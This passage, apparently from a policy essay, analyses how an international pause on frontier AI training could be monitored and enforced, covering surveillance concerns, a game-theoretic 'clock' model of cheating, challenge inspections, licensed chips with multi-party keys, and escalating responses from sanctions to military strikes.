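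Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) makes the case for host countries' sovereignty. It examines a leaked US draft rule that would have set stricter conditions for larger chip purchases. Companies buying more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed security assurances from their own government, along with investment in American AI. According to the analysis, American officials might also claim the right to enter data centers abroad and read their logs. Washington would then increasingly manage a data center on the host country's soil, making it what the analysis calls an American "enclave".

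The analysis comes from a Chinese university, and the US government withdrew the draft in March 2026. But the objection would also apply to a treaty. Under the Scher proposal, the United States and China would lead the council in charge, so a host country could face inspections under rules that two larger powers had mostly written.

Some governments have accepted strict terms to get chips. The United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and in 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced chips to companies there and in Saudi Arabia. Plan A would likewise promise smaller countries a share of the world's computing power if they joined. This offer could win over governments that want chips, but it would not protect their secrets from inspection.

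### From data centers to people

Critics of Plan A have said it would lead to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten post that argues against them. The objection deserves a fuller statement than those phrases give it.

A pause has to become more intrusive to keep working because, as algorithms improve, dangerous AI can be developed on smaller computers. Inspectors who begin with a few hundred data centers must move on to university laboratories, offices and eventually homes. A surveillance state could develop this way without anyone intending it, since inspectors could justify each expansion by pointing to a real gap in the monitoring, and anyone who objected would seem to be defending a route to catastrophe.

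The pause would also have to restrict ideas, since a better training method can undo a limit on chips. Scientists would need government approval to publish papers, including mathematical ones. Officials would install monitoring software on researchers' computers and search people's chatbot conversations for forbidden research. Many scientists would avoid the subject, including research that might show the pause to be unnecessary.

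A government with the power to enforce a pause could use it against its opponents. It could accuse a critical newspaper or a rival's campaign of hiding a training run, search its computers and switch off its servers, while keeping the evidence secret for security reasons. Courts would struggle to check such a claim, and nobody could check it in a country without independent courts. Even if the government that created the system never abused it, a later one might, since a pause might last for decades.

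The Astral Codex Ten post replies that controlling AI chips affects very few people. It compares Plan A to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most other people hardly notice. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them. The author guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. Ordinary laptops and phones would need no license.

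The strength of this reply depends on the compute threshold. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each threshold in about ten months, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $31,000.

| Training run | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Who might own that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | $310 million | Large AI and cloud companies, governments |
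| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | $31 million | Smaller cloud companies, research institutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | $3.1 million | Startups, university departments |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 | $31,000 | A single laboratory or a wealthy hobbyist |

The comparison with medicine factories is fair at 10^26 FLOP. It weakens between 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, where the rules start to cover universities and small companies and satellites can no longer identify the buildings. It mostly fails at 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the Scher treaty requires approval. The treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would exempt small owners from routine inspections, but the approval rule would still apply to them, and officials could enforce it only by investigating people.

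Personal computers are a more distant problem. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could secretly take over that many. The plan suggests limiting sales or redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI if the number of devices seems likely to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth. The problem could arrive sooner if training comes to need less compute. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, training a model of the same ability would take only about one device in 2,000 to 4,000 after three years. This assumes that new methods would help slow, scattered devices as much as data centers, which is unlikely.

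The critics fear restrictions on research as well as chip control. These restrictions would affect what people may write and discuss, whatever the compute threshold, and the comparison with medicine factories does not address them.

The Astral Codex Ten post argues that governments and companies already watch people closely. It cites the case of a gunman who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned his account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. The post points out that Plan A would stop consumer AI services from keeping users' conversations. But the case also supports the critics, because it shows that police can come to use records a company keeps for another purpose. Searching conversations for forbidden research to enforce a pause would create more such records, and a rule against keeping them would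 make the searches harder to verify.

The post also argues that doing nothing could concentrate power even more, because the company or government that won the AI race might dominate everyone else. Plan A would spread chips and research widely to prevent this. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. But it would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any licensed data center. The post concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the requirement to share research. Two governments and a few companies would then control the strongest AI, and the public would have no independent way to check how they used the monitoring system.

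## From an alarm to a response

A government considering cheating on a pause will ask how its rival would respond if it found out. Good monitoring deters cheating only if the likely response is harsh and quick enough to deny the government what it hoped to gain.

### When cheating does not pay

Suppose first that the violator keeps the benefit of cheating even after its rival finds out. If G is the gain, L the loss from the penalty and p the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

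p × L > G

If the gain from cheating (G) is 10 and the loss if caught (L) is 40, a 30 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because the expected loss is 0.3 × 40, or 12. If G is 100, as it might be for a model that gave one country a decisive military lead, even certain detection would not be enough, because the loss would still be only 40. Better monitoring would not help in that case, and the rival would need to impose a larger penalty or find a way to take the gain away.

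It can take the gain away by responding before the secret project produces anything useful. The violator then collects G only if nobody detects the project in time, and the condition becomes

p × L > (1 − p) × G

With the same loss of 40 and gain of 100, p has to be above 71 percent to deter cheating. Monitors with a 10 percent chance of finding the project each month have a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year. If the project needs only six months, the same monitors have a 47 percent chance of finding it in time, so cheating is worth the risk again.

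### A clock that runs during the pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues that during a long pause, a secret project would need less and less time to finish because the world would keep making chips.

In his main example, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop. If the follower secretly restarts, it advances partly by picking up the leader's methods, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, and partly by its own research. The first source dries up as the gap narrows, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is

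T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × gap / a)

where δ is the share of the gap that borrowed methods close each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research. This is how a six-month lead can take 12 months to erase. If the follower's research speed doubles, the 12 months fall to about eight.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. In his full model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later, although neither country has advanced.

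The penalty in this model is simply that the leader restarts too, which returns both countries to the race. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for a mutual pause and 1.0 for a race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. If q is the chance of detection in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

which requires a q of about 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, monitors have to work faster to reach 32 percent, and faster monitoring costs more. Both countries will pay for it only while the pause, after that cost, is still worth at least the 1.0 they would get from racing.

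| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest monitoring that still deters (average time to find a secret project) | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The fastest monitoring that both sides would pay for takes 18 months on average to find a secret project. That is good enough until month 18.9, after which the follower needs less than 6.89 months to catch up. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8. By then, the time left in the planned 36-month pause is shorter than a cheater would need, so Gan's model no longer applies. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

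Slow decisions also shorten the pause. The date falls from 18.9 to 14.8 if the leader needs one month after the alarm to restart, and to 10.9 if it needs two.

### What month 18.9 rests on

The reasoning behind the clock depends on few assumptions. If chips accumulate and a secret project can use them, a project that restarts later will progress faster, so deterrence will require better monitoring. A treaty could therefore slow the clock by limiting chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban research on more efficient AI chips but let factories keep making existing designs under supervision. Secret improvements in algorithms would speed the clock up.

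The dates depend on assumptions and judgments. Gan based the values 2.5, 1.0, 3.2 and 0.6 on assumptions about survival and control for which, he writes, no evidence exists. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are forecasters' judgments from Plan A. Gan also holds the follower's time to respond to cheating by the leader constant at 12 months. If that period shrinks as chips accumulate, the date can be as early as month 12.4. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start unless monitoring became cheaper.

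Estimates of what monitoring would cost are also guesses, and they cover only resources. In a podcast summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. That is cheap for the countries involved. Revealing secrets to inspectors may be a bigger drawback than the expense, but Gan leaves it out.

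Another assumption is that the follower gains a decisive advantage by passing a paused leader. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. If only that final level matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

The threat to restart may also be empty, however good the monitoring, because carrying it out would endanger the country that made it. Gan's main example assumes fairly mild risks, but in the scenario from which he takes his other inputs, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, and the rival would know it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months,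 but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

Even when deterrence works, it only makes cheating unattractive on average. At the 32 percent threshold, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring as the two countries in the example would pay for.

### From a signal to a finding

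Most first alarms would probably be false, as the power-meter estimates showed, so somebody has to investigate before anyone restarts development or punishes a suspected violator. Gan's model assumes that every alarm is true.

Baker and colleagues list the options in order of severity. The monitors can first ask for an explanation. If the answer does not satisfy them, they can rerun more of the suspicious site's work, interview more of its staff and point more satellites at it. This is slow and expensive, like remeasuring the material at a nuclear plant, but the expense gives operators a reason to keep good records.

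The next step is to relax the rules on secrecy. A test that normally gives only a pass or fail could release more detail. More people could also read what the operator has declared, starting with its own employees. In the worst case, foreign inspectors could read the operator's code.

In an emergency, the monitors could demand that the operator switch chips off while they investigate. At $2 an hour for an H100, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, idling 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million. That seems a reasonable price for ruling out a run at a known site, though it would not rule out a run at a hidden one.

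Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for unclear incidents, to deter a government from breaking the rules through many small ones. These penalties are harder to defend. In the more favorable of the earlier estimates, about 40 percent of the alarms that survived a second check were real, so about six in ten partial penalties would fall on an operator that had done nothing wrong. A sanction is also harder to take back than an inspection.

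Under the Scher treaty, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The accuser can then ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Executive Council approves the inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it during that time. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

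If the council decided at once, inspectors could enter a site about six days after the complaint. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would still be training, because it needs 29 days to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A site with 10,000 would have reached the ceiling three days before the inspectors arrived.

### Who decides

The council may delay a decision or never reach one. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory and a finding that it had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues modeled the inspection clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the inspected state no such veto.

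The council could still discipline other countries. Enforcement between its two members would depend on a separate article, which lets any party act on "credible evidence" and has the council review the action afterward.

| Question | Scher treaty | Plan A | RAND report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can look into a suspicion? | The council, by consensus, and the intelligence services of each country | Each country can check the others | The verifying side, with the other side's cooperation |
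| Who judges? | The council, by consensus | No single global regulator | Left open |
| Who acts? | The council, or any party on its own | Each country regulates its own companies, and the United States or China could eventually halt licensed chips | The "enforcing parties", preferably with several approvals |

Plan A avoids a powerful world regulator, but two governments could look at the same data and disagree. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He also thinks it is unrealistic to go from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, as the scenario does.

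Another objection to leaving each country to police its own companies comes from an opinion piece from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). It argues that American developers would more or less obey a treaty because it has the force of law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not. This is a prediction about China's intentions, which monitoring is supposed to test. But the two countries do differ in one respect, because an American company that received an illegal order could go to court and a Chinese company probably could not. The piece also compares the problem to arms control with the Soviet Union, where an accusation about one violation took a long time to settle even though the evidence was plain.

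### Six years over a radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside a country could help guide a missile defense, which the treaty restricted. The Soviet Union still began building a huge one near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia.

American analysts found the radar in satellite pictures in 1983. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that it was almost certainly a violation. Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking objects in space. The two governments' standing commission for such disputes failed to resolve this one. In September 1987 the Soviet government let members of Congress visit the unfinished site, and the next month it suspended construction. The Reagan administration said in 1988 that it would conclude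 no new strategic arms agreement while the radar remained. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989.

Nobody disputed the building's existence or location, but the two sides argued for six years about its purpose. An accused AI developer could similarly argue that a suspicious job was permitted research. The delay did limited damage because the radar never came into operation. In Gan's example, the leader has at most a year to respond, so a six-year delay would be too long.

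### Chips that stop without a license

One way to avoid waiting for slow political decisions is to build the response into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this to payroll tax, which employers withhold from wages so that workers can't avoid paying it.

In one version of offline licensing, each chip counts its operations against a budget. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply until its owner loads a new license, signed with the licensing authority's secret key. The license can arrive on a storage device, so the chip does not have to be online. Intel already sells processors with features that it can activate after the sale.

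A chip with a remote off switch runs until it receives a command to stop, so an owner could defeat a simple version by unplugging the network cable. A license expires whether or not anyone can reach the chip, which makes it the better tool against a government that has stopped cooperating.

How quickly licensing stops a site's chips depends on how much computation each license allows. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 H100s with a week's license could do about a quarter of a 10^24 FLOP ceiling before they stopped. A site with 100,000 H100s could do 24 times the ceiling in the same week. To keep the larger site below the ceiling, each license would have to last less than seven hours.

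Such short licenses would make mistakes more disruptive. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails for technical reasons. If 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI's count of the existing stock, renewed once a week, about 290 would stop by mistake each day. If they renewed every six hours, about 8,100 would. An outage at the licensing authority that outlasted the licenses would stop every chip, including those that hospitals or power companies depended on. A saboteur could stop them all by causing such an outage. Someone who stole the signing key could forge licenses for a forbidden run.

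Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips through a software update within a year, but a well-funded opponent might tamper with it. A stronger design, which puts each chip in a sealed box with a small supervising processor, needs several years of research. An operator could get around a limit on each chip by splitting a large run into small pieces, so the processors would have to pass along signed receipts that add up the computation used for each model.

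None of this affects chips that monitors have not found. Scher and colleagues point out that the owner of a secret data center would decline the update. Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors would still have to find older clusters and chip factories before locked chips could give much assurance.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever issued the licenses could also refuse them for reasons unrelated to the pause, such as to shut down a rival's AI during a trade dispute or a war. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring approval from several parties, which could guard against this, depending on which action needs their signatures.

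If every license needs signatures from both Washington and Beijing, either government can stop the other's chips by withholding its signature. But if a shutdown needs both signatures, the violator can block it by refusing to sign. Adding a third party and requiring two of the three signatures for a shutdown avoids both problems, as long as the third party is independent.

That arrangement would still miss some violations. The accused country will never sign against itself, so both of the other countries must sign. If each recognizes a real violation 90 percent of the time, both will sign for 81 percent of real violations. If each wrongly signs against an innocent country 1 percent of the time, both will do so only 0.01 percent of the time. These figures assume that the two governments judge independently, but they would tend to make the same mistake if they read the same misleading sensor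 data.

A milder design would let the other side see which licenses are issued but not block them. A known group of the inspected country's own chips would issue its licenses, and foreign monitors would watch everything that went in and out of that group. This would remove most of the danger of abuse, but it would also remove the automatic penalty.

### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

If the chips keep running, other countries have to apply pressure. The Scher treaty lets the council demand more monitoring, make a violator give up hardware and call for sanctions. Its article on "Protective Actions" permits measures as severe as sabotage and military attack. Governments must try milder measures first, except in emergencies.

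| Response | What it could do | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | Raise the cost of cheating over months or years | The target restricts its own exports or leaves the treaty |
| Cutting off new chips | Limit later training runs, but not a run on chips already in place | The target turns to smuggling and expels inspectors |
| Cyber sabotage | Delay a project without an open attack | The victim cannot tell how far the intrusion goes and prepares for a wider attack |
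| Seizing chips | End a run and keep the hardware as evidence | Foreign agents or soldiers confront local forces |
| Military strike | Destroy a known site | The target strikes back, possibly starting a war between nuclear powers |

The milder measures are slow compared with a training run, and some have already become less effective. China already faces American controls on chip exports, so it has less to lose from a cut-off than a country that can buy chips freely. Sanctions between the United States and China would also hurt the country that imposed them.

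Sabotage can be faster. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. A similar attack on a data center could corrupt a training run and look like an ordinary fault. Secrecy lowers the pressure to retaliate but weakens deterrence, because a government that mistakes sabotage for an accident does not learn that cheating is punished.

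A violator will discount any penalty it doubts its rival would carry out. If p is the chance of detection, c is the chance that the rival follows through, and L is the violator's loss if it does, the expected penalty is p × c × L. Suppose the violator would lose 1,000 from a strike and detection is 80 percent likely. If the violator believes there is a 5 percent chance that its rival would risk a war, the expected penalty is only 40. A sanction that is certain to follow detection and causes a loss of 60 would deter it more, because the expected penalty is 48.

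Scher and colleagues spell out the military option because they think clear consequences deter better. Under their limits, the attacking country must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression, but a country that denied the violation would have little reason to keep that promise. The council is supposed to review whether the attack was justified, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves.

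Plan A leaves declared data centers open to destruction, so each side could punish the other by striking sites whose locations it already knows. But the forbidden training run would probably be outside those data centers and would continue after the strike. Even a strike on the right building could not recover a model that someone had already copied. A strike could also end the monitoring, as happened in Iran, where inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium after the bombing began.
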